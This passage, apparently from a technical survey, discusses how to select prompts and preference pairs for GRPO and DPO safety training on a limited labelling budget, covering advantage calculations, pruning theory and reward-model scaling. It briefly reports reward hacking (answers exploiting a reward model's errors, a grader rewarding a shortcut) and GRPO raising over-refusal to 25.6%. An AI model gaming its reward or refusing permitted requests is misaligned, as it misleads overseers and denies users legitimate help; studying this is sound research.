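2. A grader gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group average:

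$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. An update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable. A separate penalty limits drift from the reference model.

PPO needs a second large model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computing.

Suppose the model answers the question about the neighbour's dog eight times, and the grader gives 1 to a refusal and 0 to a poisoning recipe. With two refusals, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each refusal has an advantage of 1.73 and each recipe has an advantage of −0.58. With only one refusal, its advantage rises to 2.65, so training reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rarer.

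If all eight answers get the same grade, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the grades, and only the drift penalty still acts. If each answer succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the probability that eight sampled answers are all correct or all wrong is below 0.01 at $p = 0.5$, about 0.17 at 0.2 or 0.8, about 0.66 at 0.05 or 0.95, and 1 at $p = 0$. A prompt that the model nearly always fails is therefore as uninformative as one it nearly always gets right.

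*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) examined 215,608 mathematics problems and estimated that 44% of them produce no gradient with groups of eight sampled answers. With groups of 64, the estimate falls to 17%. Larger groups make no difference for the 11% of problems whose measured success rate was exactly 0 or 1.

Some methods discard groups whose answers all receive the same grade. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. In safety training, *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) leaves out prompts that the model always fails or always passes. Both approaches need grades first, so they save training time but not the work of grading.

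### The hardest tenth of a mathematics dataset

Pikus and colleagues set a budget of 10% of the training prompts, so each subset had about 747 of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. Before training, each model answered every problem five times, and the share of correct final answers gave the problem's success rate. The hard subset contained the problems with the lowest success rates, the easy subset those with the highest, and the medium subset those around the median. A random subset served as the baseline. Each run took 1,000 steps, with one problem and eight answers per step.

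The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.49 | 26.69 | 29.49 | 34.19 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.26 | 24.34 | 34.87 | 39.42 |
| Phi-4 | 14.94 | 28.51 | 36.16 | 37.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.54 | 39.42 | 39.35 | 40.33 |

The hard subset led for every model. Its advantage over the easy subset was often enormous, but a developer would otherwise sample at random, and over random sampling the advantage was 4.7, 4.6, 1.1 and 1.0 points. With 1,319 test problems and accuracy near 90%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the results for Phi-4 and Llama could be chance. The tables also give no spread across training runs. (The abstract mentions gains of up to 47%, but the largest in the tables is 40.33 points.)

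Pikus and colleagues explain the pattern by how often the eight grades in a step differed. For Qwen3-4B, they differed in 34% of steps with hard problems, 19% with random ones and 4% with easy ones, which the model soon solved every time. Llama started out weaker at GSM8K, so even its easy problems gave mixed grades in 21% of steps, and the choice of subset mattered less. Across models and subsets, the share of steps with mixed grades accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in gains. Other factors must matter too, because medium problems gave mixed grades more often than random ones for all four models but led to smaller gains for three.

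In a second experiment, the team split 1,000 GSM8K problems by whether the model solved them at least 25% of the time. Qwen3-4B reached 84% accuracy after training on the 409 problems below that threshold and 77% after training on all 1,000. If the result holds up, a developer could get higher accuracy by training only on the hard problems, which were fewer than half the set here.

The evidence from outside GSM8K is limited. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, training on the hard subset again worked best for all three models tested, but that subset was a tenth of the training set, or only 12 prompts. The team also gave the Qwen3-4B models eight attempts at each of 15 much harder competition questions. The model trained on hard problems solved six, the untrained model five, and the model trained on medium problems four. The paper calls this a meaningful gain, but the model trained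 on hard problems solved only one more question than the untrained model.

The starting scores are also puzzling. A gain of 34.19 points means that Qwen3-4B began below 66%, but *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 84.7% on GSM8K before any further training. Pikus and colleagues used compressed versions of their models, which may explain part of the gap. The grader may also have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. If so, some of the "hard" problems tested answer formatting, which a model can learn from a few hundred examples.

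The biggest difficulty for a developer with a labelling budget is that calculating the success rates requires a reference answer to every problem. Pikus and colleagues had all 7,473 reference answers before they chose 747 problems. A developer without those answers would need a substitute, such as how often the five attempts agree, but this would miss problems on which the model makes the same mistake every time.

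### Prompts that are too hard

Five attempts cannot distinguish a prompt the model never solves from one it sometimes solves. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, it still has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts. The hardest tenth of GSM8K probably contained many such problems, and these are the ones that can later produce mixed groups.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used a stricter threshold and got the opposite result. It counted a mathematics problem as hard if the starting model failed all eight attempts. For two Qwen2.5-Math models, training on hard problems helped least and training on medium problems helped most. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset, which also included the hard ones.

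In the paper, a model was also trained on one problem at a time. Some hard problems improved its general accuracy, but many reduced it sharply. In one example, the model answered a geometry problem without any reasoning, and the grader rewarded it because the final number was right. If this is the only correct answer among eight, its advantage is 2.65, so GRPO strongly reinforces the shortcut.

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) found that easier prompts gave larger gains early in training and harder ones gave larger gains later. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), moving from medium prompts to moderately harder ones improved results across three seeds, but moving to even harder ones reduced them. Both results suggest choosing prompts that the current model solves some of the time, and remeasuring its success rate as it improves. These are roughly the hardest prompts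 in the pool only if it contains few that the model can't solve.

### Hard prompts in self-play

Xiao and colleagues studied a method that combines sampled answers with DPO. The model writes five answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a comparison. To measure difficulty, the team averaged the scores of ten sampled answers to each prompt and treated a low average as the sign of a hard prompt. This measure requires no human labels for the new prompts, so a developer could use it to select prompts before labelling.

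One study trained on the hardest quarter of about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts and, separately, on three random sets of equal size from the rest. The figures are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

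Training on hard prompts alone still improved every model. But Tulu and Mistral both did slightly better when the team removed the hard prompts from the full dataset. The gap between training on hard and easier prompts nearly disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the paper attributes to that model's greater ability.

Replacing the preferred answer to each of the hardest 20% of Tulu's prompts with the best of 20 attempts, or with an answer from a 70-billion-parameter model, did not clearly improve the length-corrected win rate. Using the larger model's answers for 40% of prompts lowered the win rate from 34.4% to 26.1%. Training on the prompts in order from easy to hard didn't help either.

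Removing the hardest 30% of prompts raised Tulu's win rate to 36.9%, while removing a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%. For Mistral, removing the hardest 50% worked best. The team compared these shares on AlpacaEval 2 itself. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the gains over the full dataset were only about half a point.

These results probably conflict with those of Pikus and colleagues partly because GRPO with right-or-wrong grades ignores a group of answers that are all wrong, while self-play still turns five bad answers into a comparison, with the least bad one as the preferred response. The two measures of difficulty also differ. A success rate has the same meaning for every problem, but training on comparisons doesn't fix how a reward model's average score should vary between prompts. A reward model that scores detailed answers higher could give low scores to eight good refusals, and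 a developer who removed the "hardest" prompts would then be removing harmful requests.

### Why a hard prompt is not a hard pair

A prompt is hard if the model usually answers it badly, while a pair is hard if its two responses are close in quality. Suppose the model answers the question about the dog eight times, giving seven poisoning recipes and one refusal. The prompt is hard, but pairing the refusal with any recipe gives an easy comparison. If all eight answers were considerate refusals, the prompt would be easy, but any two refusals would make a hard pair.

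The advantage of hard prompts in mathematics therefore does not support buying labels for near-ties or contradict the evidence for easy pairs, although Wibisono and colleagues found that easier examples also did better with GRPO. A developer who selects hard prompts still has to decide which answers to compare. If the sampled answers to a prompt are seven poisoning recipes and one refusal, 21 of the 28 possible pairs compare one recipe with another, so a developer who picks pairs at random will, on average, use three-quarters of the labels to rank recipes.

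A mathematics developer pays for a reference answer, which can be used to grade any number of attempts. In the GSM8K runs, about 747 reference answers were enough to grade 8,000 attempts. Safety prompts rarely have a single correct string to match, and a preference label covers only two responses. A developer who wants to use GRPO for safety would normally train a reward model on labelled comparisons and use it to grade other responses. Adding hard prompts at that stage takes more computing time but no further labels, so the labelling budget has to be spent on making the reward model accurate on answers to those prompts.

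### Safety training with a learned grader

Groups with identical grades occur in safety training too. When Chen and colleagues used GRPO on harmful prompts and graded each answer as safe or unsafe, half of the groups contained eight unsafe answers and no safe ones. The model most needed to improve on these prompts, but it could not learn from their grades what a safe answer looks like.

A developer can instead supply a safe answer and train the model to imitate it. Chen and colleagues added this to GRPO along with several other changes. On Qwen3-8B, their full method had an average error of 1.9% across three tests of harmful answers and one of over-refusal, compared with 4.7% without the safe answers and 15.5% for ordinary GRPO. Most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO came from the other changes. For a prompt that the model always fails, one written safe answer may help more than many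 labels comparing unsafe ones.

Prompts can also be too easy when a model already refuses most harmful requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used GRPO on 1,000 prompts to make a small reasoning model safer. The rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%, and exploratory runs with 30 to 800 prompts produced no improvement comparable to that of the team's own method. About 85% of the model's responses to harmful test requests were already safe before this training, so many groups may have contained eight safe answers with the same grade. During training, Latif and colleagues also added instructions to refuse harmful requests, so that the model would produce some safe answers to difficult prompts. Such instructions can make those prompts too easy as well. If they raise the chance of a safe answer from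 50% to 95%, the chance that all eight answers get the same grade rises from under 1% to 66%.

A reward model that gives fractional scores avoids exact ties, but GRPO can then give a tiny difference that may be noise as much weight as a large one. Suppose four refusals score 2.01 and four score 1.99. After division by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four answers had scored 3 and four had scored −3. The same calculation can give a positive advantage to the least harmful of eight harmful answers.

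Selecting prompts with low scores also selects the reward model's mistakes. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, the model fails 70 and the reward model rejects good answers to another 30. The hardest tenth then consists of these 100 prompts, and the grades are wrong for 30% of them, compared with about 3% in a random tenth.

These errors can make the model less useful. Suppose a dog owner asks which household substances are poisonous, and the model gives seven helpful answers and one refusal. If the reward model misclassifies the question as harmful, it scores the refusal 1 and the others 0. The prompt looks hard, so the developer selects it, and GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of 2.65. A wrong reference answer in mathematics usually does less damage, because the model is unlikely to produce that wrong number and the whole group scores zero. But a safety-trained model readily produces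 refusals. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO reduced harmful answers on the HarmBench test from 52% to 19%, but over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. The experiment doesn't show how much of that rise came from wrong grades.

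## How the size of the budget changes which examples to choose

Studies may disagree about whether easy or hard pairs work better partly because they used different numbers of comparisons. Deng and colleagues got better results from easy pairs with 2,000 comparisons, while Qi and colleagues got better results from hard pairs with roughly 6,000 from UltraFeedback. Research on image classification gives some reason to expect this pattern, since the best choice there can switch from easy to hard examples as the amount of data grows.

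### A student, a teacher and clean labels

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, derived the switch for a very simple learner. A "teacher" is a fixed list of $N$ weights, $T$. It gives each example $x$ the label $+1$ if the weighted sum $T\cdot x$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. A "student" with $N$ weights of its own tries to recover the teacher from $P$ labelled examples. Pruning works as follows:

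1. Train a first student, the probe, briefly on all $P$ examples.
2. Calculate each example's margin, $m = y\,(J\cdot x)$, where $y$ is the label and $J$ is the probe's weights. A large margin means an easy example.
3. Keep a fraction $f$ of the examples, either the easiest or the hardest.
4. Train a new student on those alone.

A preference comparison with a linear reward has the same form. The input $x$ is the feature difference between the two responses, $T$ is the vector of true reward weights, and the size of $T\cdot x$ is the reward gap.

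When $P$ is small relative to $N$, keeping the hardest examples gives a higher error than random pruning, and keeping the easiest works better. When $P$ is large, keeping the hardest examples works best. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples give the student a coarse outline of the teacher's rule, while hard ones add detail that is useful only once the student has that outline.

A case with two features shows why. The teacher uses only the first feature, and inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so a student whose weights point 18° away from the teacher's is wrong on 10% of inputs. The student's weights always point at the middle of the directions that fit the labels so far. After one easy example, $(2, 1)$, they are 27° off and the error is 15%. After one hard example instead, $(0.1, 2)$, they are 87° off and the student does little better than chance, because the example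 lies almost entirely along the irrelevant feature. A second example of each kind, on the other side of the teacher's direction, reverses the order. With $(2, -0.2)$ as the second easy example, the error falls to 6%. With $(0.2, -2)$ as the second hard example, the directions that fit both labels span less than 9°, and the error falls below 1%. With thousands of features, narrowing the directions this much takes a great many hard examples.

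The theory assumes a teacher who never makes a mistake, and this assumption matters most for hard examples. If the first feature were the reward and labellers followed the Bradley-Terry model, the label on $(0.1, 2)$ would be wrong 48% of the time and the label on $(2, 1)$ only 12% of the time. The two hard labels would both be right 29% of the time, compared with 78% for the two easy labels. A developer would need many more hard comparisons to average out the errors, so with real labellers the switch should come later than the theory predicts.

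The scores also have to be accurate. A probe that points 10° away from the teacher misclassifies under 6% of examples. Yet according to the theory, keeping less than 24% of the examples then brings no further benefit, even with unlimited data. At 20°, that threshold rises to 46%. A developer who can label 5,000 of 100,000 pairs keeps only 5%. If the 24% threshold applied to that pool, choosing from all 100,000 would be little better than choosing from about 21,000.

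Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained an image classifier on pruned versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also fine-tuned a model that had already trained on a much larger image collection, and a well-chosen 10% of CIFAR-10 worked as well as the full set. Safety training is closer to this second case because it also starts from a capable model. That starting point may also explain why the theory is wrong about the effect of model size for preference data. In the theory, a given dataset is scarcer for a model with more weights, which should favour easy examples. But in the Selective DPO experiments, larger models could use a larger share of the hard ones.

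### Typical examples first

In *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022), Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall reached a similar conclusion about unlabelled examples. They measure the budget by the number of labels, whereas Sorscher and colleagues measure scarcity by the size of the dataset before pruning. A developer with 100,000 unlabelled pairs and money for 1,000 labels has plenty of data by Sorscher's measure but perhaps very little by Hacohen's. The number of labels is the more useful guide here, because a probe can learn margins only from labelled pairs.

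Their model divides the data into a typical region, containing a share $p$ of the examples, and an atypical region that takes more labels to learn. If $m_1$ labels go to the first and $m_2$ to the second, the total error is

$$p\,E(m_1) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2)$$

where $E$ is a falling error curve and $\alpha$ sets how much each label in the atypical region is worth. Hacohen and colleagues use the example $p = 0.8$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and an exponential curve. To give it a realistic scale, let $E(x) = e^{-x/100}$. Think of the typical region as plainly harmful requests and the atypical one as borderline questions, such as the dog owner who asks which household substances are poisonous. The table shows the total error when the labels follow the natural 80:20 split, and when the developer moves a tenth of them from one region to the other.

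| Labels | Natural split | A tenth moved to typical examples | A tenth moved to atypical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 35.4% | 32.8% | 38.6% |
| 1,000 | 16.4% | 18.1% | 14.9% |

The best policy switches at about 470 labels. By then the model makes almost no errors in the typical region, so more labels there barely help. This calculation assumes that labels in one region teach the model nothing about the other, which is too strict for a language model. It also assumes that enough labels remove all error.

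The practical method, TypiClust, needs no labels to start. It clusters the unlabelled examples by their embeddings and picks the most typical example from each of the largest clusters that have no label yet. An example is typical if its 20 nearest neighbours are close to it. A classifier trained with ten labels chosen this way, and the rest of CIFAR-10 unlabelled, reached 93.2% accuracy, a 39.4% improvement over random selection. Picking typical images without clustering produced near-duplicates, and picking a random image from each cluster lost much of the gain.

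At small budgets, uncertainty sampling fails even when the uncertainty scores are good, because the most uncertain images are a poor choice for a barely trained model. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by taking the scores from a network that had trained on all of CIFAR-10. Choosing the most uncertain images by these much better scores did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling.

A typical example in this sense can still be a hard pair, such as two similar refusals to a common request. The result therefore supports starting with common kinds of request more strongly than starting with large reward gaps.

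### Finding out which regime applies

The switching point depends on the task, so a developer can't look it up. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2023) estimates it from the labels already bought. Its method, SelectAL, makes three copies of the labelled set and removes about 5% of the examples from each, taking the most typical from the first, the most atypical from the second, and random ones from the third. It then trains a model on each copy. The next labels should go to the kind of example whose removal hurts the model most.

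The rule for choosing which examples to remove must not use their labels. Hacohen and Weinshall found no switching point when they removed examples with BADGE, a method that uses the trained model to find uncertain and varied examples. Removing the examples BADGE picked always looked better than removing random ones, probably because a model has little left to learn from examples it was already trained on.

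The table gives test accuracy for random sampling, BADGE, and ProbCover, which favours typical images. ImageNet-50 is a set of photographs in 50 classes.

| Dataset | Labels | Random | ProbCover | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 31.8% | 35.1% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 76.0% | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 87.2% | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet-50 | 200 | 9.3% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
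| ImageNet-50 | 8,000 | 61.8% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| ImageNet-50 | 30,000 | 79.8% | 77.7% | 80.8% |

In every experiment, SelectAL chose typical examples first, then random ones, then atypical ones as the budget grew, and it matched the better of the specialised methods at each budget. The gains from choosing well were small. At 30,000 labels, BADGE beat random sampling by about one point, and in the middle range active selection gave no benefit. The worst mistake at a large budget was to keep choosing typical examples, which lost two points on ImageNet-50.

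### When only a small share is kept

Both theories suggest that a developer who picks the right end of the scale will beat random sampling. But Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, found that this often fails when little data is kept. They used CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100, to test three scores that favour difficult images. When they kept 30% of the images or less, random pruning generally gave more accurate models, although one score came close when they calculated it after a single pass through the data.

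Ayed and Hayou argue that selecting examples by a score cut-off leaves out whole regions of the data, however large the dataset is. The harm is worst when the score depends on the label. Suppose 1,000 comparisons each set a refusal against a poisoning recipe, and 50 of the labels favour the recipe by mistake. A filter that keeps the 5% with the highest loss under a good model keeps exactly those 50, and a model trained on them learns to prefer recipes. Ayed and Hayou saw this in a simulation with a million examples and noisy labels. When they kept the hardest 20%, the remaining labels in much of the space were the opposite of the usual ones.

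When the pruning score depends on the label, a sufficiently flexible model will provably keep some avoidable error if the fraction of data kept is too small, even with unlimited data. Random pruning doesn't have this problem. A developer who selects pairs before labelling is better off, because the selection can't be biased towards wrong labels, but the model still learns nothing from the part of the pool that is ignored.

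A partial remedy is to spend some of the budget on randomly chosen pairs. Suppose the pool has 100,000 pairs and the developer can label 10,000. The developer takes 9,000 by score and 1,000 at random from the remaining 91,000, and gives each random pair a weight of 91 in the training loss because it represents 91 of the remaining pairs. On average, the weighted loss then equals the loss over the whole pool. In the simulation, this mixture needed a third to a half as many examples as random pruning when pruning was moderate, but random pruning still did better when only 10% of the examples were kept. On the images, the mixture could beat random pruning if Ayed and Hayou chose the split well, though not always by a significant margin. They conclude that the random share should be larger when pruning is severe.

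The conflict with Sorscher and colleagues is smaller than it looks. On a synthetic dataset with clean labels and a linear rule, which is close to the teacher-student theory, a difficulty score beat random pruning once there was enough data. The same score did badly on datasets with a nonlinear rule or noisy labels. The proofs are also limited because they let the dataset grow while the model stays the same size, and Ayed and Hayou acknowledge that the problem might in theory appear only in unrealistically large models. The 30% boundary isn't fixed for preference data either, since the hardest tenth of Qi and colleagues' data did better than a random tenth.

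Nearly all of these experiments used photographs, which have one correct class and mostly reliable labels. To test this directly on preference comparisons, researchers could train the same starting model on easy, hard or random pairs from one pool, with budgets of, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labels.

### Reward models trained on few comparisons

A small budget also limits how far a developer can safely optimise the language model against the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised answers against those models. The gold score rose at first along with the smaller model's score, then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. This effect, called over-optimisation, occurred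 because the answers had begun to exploit the smaller model's errors.

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

The threshold applies to reward models built on GPT-3, but not to every model. Muldrew and colleagues, for example, got useful results from DPO with 256 comparisons of film reviews. Where a similar threshold does hold, the first few batches that a reward model selects are close to random samples but take extra work to choose.

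### Gains that grow with the logarithm

Gao, Schulman and Hilton didn't find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence budget, meaning how far the trained model may move from the starting model. (The measure is KL divergence, the same one that the drift penalty uses.) The gain in true reward then grows roughly as

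$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The argument treats the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the full version, a share $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt, and the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so the model can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, which gives the term in $M$. The term in $K$ arises similarly, because picking the best of $n$ sampled answers moves a model by about $\log n - 1$. If the model is allowed to move only a short distance, it can't use all the information in the labels.

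Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that achieves this growth to within a constant factor. The growth rate is the same for noisy Bradley-Terry labels, with a smaller constant that depends on the noise.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is small, extra labels don't raise the bound. Optimizing the model further doesn't raise it when $\log M$ is small, and the developer risks over-optimization. $K$ should therefore grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

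Suppose $K$ is large enough not to matter. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons multiplies the bound by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 10{,}000}{\log 1{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{4}{3}} \approx 1.15$$

so ten times as many labels raise it by about 15%. At the Skywork prices of \$0.10 to \$0.70, the extra 9,000 labels cost \$900 to \$6,300. The next tenfold increase, to 100,000, adds about 12%.

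The constants can change this a lot. If the share $p$ of responses that suit a given prompt is only 1%, the same increase in $M$ from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the full bound by 32%, because $2pM$ goes from 20 to 200. This share represents how well labels on one prompt carry over to another, and nobody knows its value for a real safety dataset.

#### The experiments

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those labels. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 general prompts, about a third of them on coding, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 only by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000. Each trained reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter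 model scored the picks. The team tried several numbers of candidate answers and recorded the highest average gain among them.

For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these gains with $R^2 = 0.992$, compared with 0.990 for $\log M$, 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$. The first two fits are close because $\sqrt{\log M}$ is almost a straight line in $\log M$ over this range. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest model's gains slightly better. With the two larger reward models and clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a small but statistically significant advantage.

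The data therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth much more firmly than square-root growth. The fitted curves also had a free starting value, so the 15% improvement comes from the simplified bound and was not measured. The recorded gains are optimistic because a developer without access to the true reward wouldn't know how many candidate answers gives the best result.

These experiments didn't train a language model, collect labels from people, or use prompts about safety. The normal distribution may suit safety particularly badly because it always leaves a slightly better answer to find, which causes the slow growth. If the true reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a poisoning recipe, no answer can earn a higher reward than the first refusal. The formula can't predict how quickly harmful answers become rarer as the developer buys more labels.

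#### Consequences for selection

On such a flat curve, a large saving in labels corresponds to a small difference in quality. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises the simplified bound by only 4%, so a selection rule that needs half as many labels as random sampling is about 4% ahead at an equal budget of 5,000. That difference is easy to miss with three training seeds, which may partly explain why random sampling looked so strong in online DPO. The removal test in SelectAL would face the same difficulty, since removing 5% of 1,000 comparisons at random lowers the bound by 0.4%. A developer would have to train many models to see which removal lowers quality the most.

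The theory can't be used to estimate how much selection could add, because it assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about the responses' rewards. Random sampling meets this condition, but scoring pairs with an existing reward model, or with one trained on earlier labels, does not. For instance, a developer could use an existing reward model to discard poor answers before pairing the rest. The labelled responses would then already be better than average, and the bound would no longer apply. Aouad and colleagues leave choosing comparisons based on earlier labels to future work.

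## What a safety comparison asks and which harms it covers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response is complete and well organised, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Labellers asked which response is more helpful should pick the complete answer, and those asked which is safer should pick the refusal.

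When a labeller picks the better or the safer of two responses, that doesn't show whether either is safe, because one of two harmful responses can still be safer than the other. A developer therefore has to decide which of three separate questions to pay labellers to answer: "Which is better?", "Which is safer?" and "Is this response safe?"

Even expert preferences are a poor substitute for safety judgements. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians compared answers to clinical cases and also rated each answer for harmlessness. In 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons, the preferred answer was rated no more harmless than the other. This includes the 4.0% of comparisons in which it was rated less harmless. The clinicians' preferences therefore often contained no information about safety. That doesn't mean they ignored safety in 46.0% of comparisons, because many of the equal ratings may come from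 pairs in which both answers were harmless.

### The four cases of a safety pair

Each response in a pair is either safe or unsafe, which gives four cases. The examples use the question about the neighbour's dog.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Example | What the label teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Refusal over poisoning recipe | To avoid the harm |
| Safe | Safe | Considerate refusal over curt one | How to be more useful without causing harm |
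| Unsafe | Unsafe | Vague recipe over precise one | Which harm is worse |
| Unsafe | Safe | Poisoning recipe over refusal | To comply with a harmful request |

A pair of unsafe responses can help a reward model learn about severity. In DPO, the same pair may make the less harmful response, such as a vague recipe, more probable, because the loss doesn't account for whether either response is acceptable.

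SafeDPO, a variant of DPO, handles these cases using a safe-or-unsafe verdict on each response. *Suan* (2026) says that SafeDPO reverses the label if the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. SafeDPO also adds a safety margin to the loss, which affects only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. *BSO* (2026) calls this margin a heuristic. For these mixed pairs, the two verdicts determine the training label, whichever response the labeller preferred. A developer who plans to train this way can buy the verdicts first, then pay for comparisons only where both responses are safe.

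When both responses are safe, the label depends on the instructions. Under the *BeaverTails* guidelines, a flat refusal counts as safe but ranks below an answer with more advice, facts and legal grounds. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also ranks terse refusals low when building pairs. It drops any prompt for which the model wrote no safe response, even though the model needs help with those prompts.

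Whether a refusal is right depends on the request, so *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses four verdicts: helpful compliance, justified refusal, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. Refusing a request that deserves a helpful answer should count as unjustified, yet a judge model's labels ranked helpful compliance above a "justified" refusal in 295 of 443 pairs. This combination never occurred when the labels for both responses shared one decision about the prompt. Labellers can make that decision once per prompt, before anyone pays for comparisons.

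### How many comparisons contrast safe with unsafe

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. They started with 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used GPT-4o-mini to check every response against a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. It classified 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs passed the filter.

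The published percentages are enough to work out all four cases by subtraction.

| Preferred, rejected | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe, safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe, safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

An unsafe response beat a safe one in only about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, although Kumar and colleagues describe the dataset's safety labels as effectively inverted. In most of the other pairs, both responses were unsafe, and the labeller may well have picked the safer one correctly. For HH-RLHF, the explanation is instead that about 73% of the full dataset comes from helpfulness conversations (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, 2024), and both responses to a harmless request are usually safe.

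At the combined rate, a budget of 10,000 labels would yield about 1,180 pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. At the Skywork prices of \$0.10 to \$0.70 per label, each of these pairs would cost roughly \$0.85 to \$5.95. Screening the responses with a model before labelling could raise the yield.

The yield also depends on the model that does the screening. *SAFER* (2025) used Llama-Guard-3-8B to apply the same test to all 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF and kept 1,300, or 0.8%. That is a tenth of the rate Kumar and colleagues found, though their subset excluded longer conversations. Kumar and colleagues also checked GPT-4o-mini against human judgements of 200 model responses. It agreed on 93%, and 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe responses labelled safe. If it made similar mistakes on the training data, some of the preferred responses it labelled safe were harmful.

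### Training from easy to hard

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether the order of training matters. Their method, Staged-Competence, works as follows:

1. The untrained model answers each prompt, and a small text encoder turns this answer, the safe response and the unsafe response into embeddings $\hat e$, $e^+$ and $e^-$.
2. Each pair gets the margin $m = \cos(\hat e, e^+) - \cos(\hat e, e^-)$. A high margin means that the model's own answer already resembles the safe response, so the pair is easy.
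3. The team sorts the pairs from easy to hard, divides them into three equal groups and trains on one group at a time with DPO.
4. Within each group, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones. About half of the group is available after a quarter of the training steps.
5. After each group, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

The starting models' safety guardrails had been deliberately removed. The table compares Staged-Competence with standard DPO and with a simpler method that only sorts the pairs. Harmful response rates are averages over three sets of harmful requests, and jailbreak rates are averages over five attacks. Over-refusal rates come from XSTest. All figures are averaged over three training seeds.

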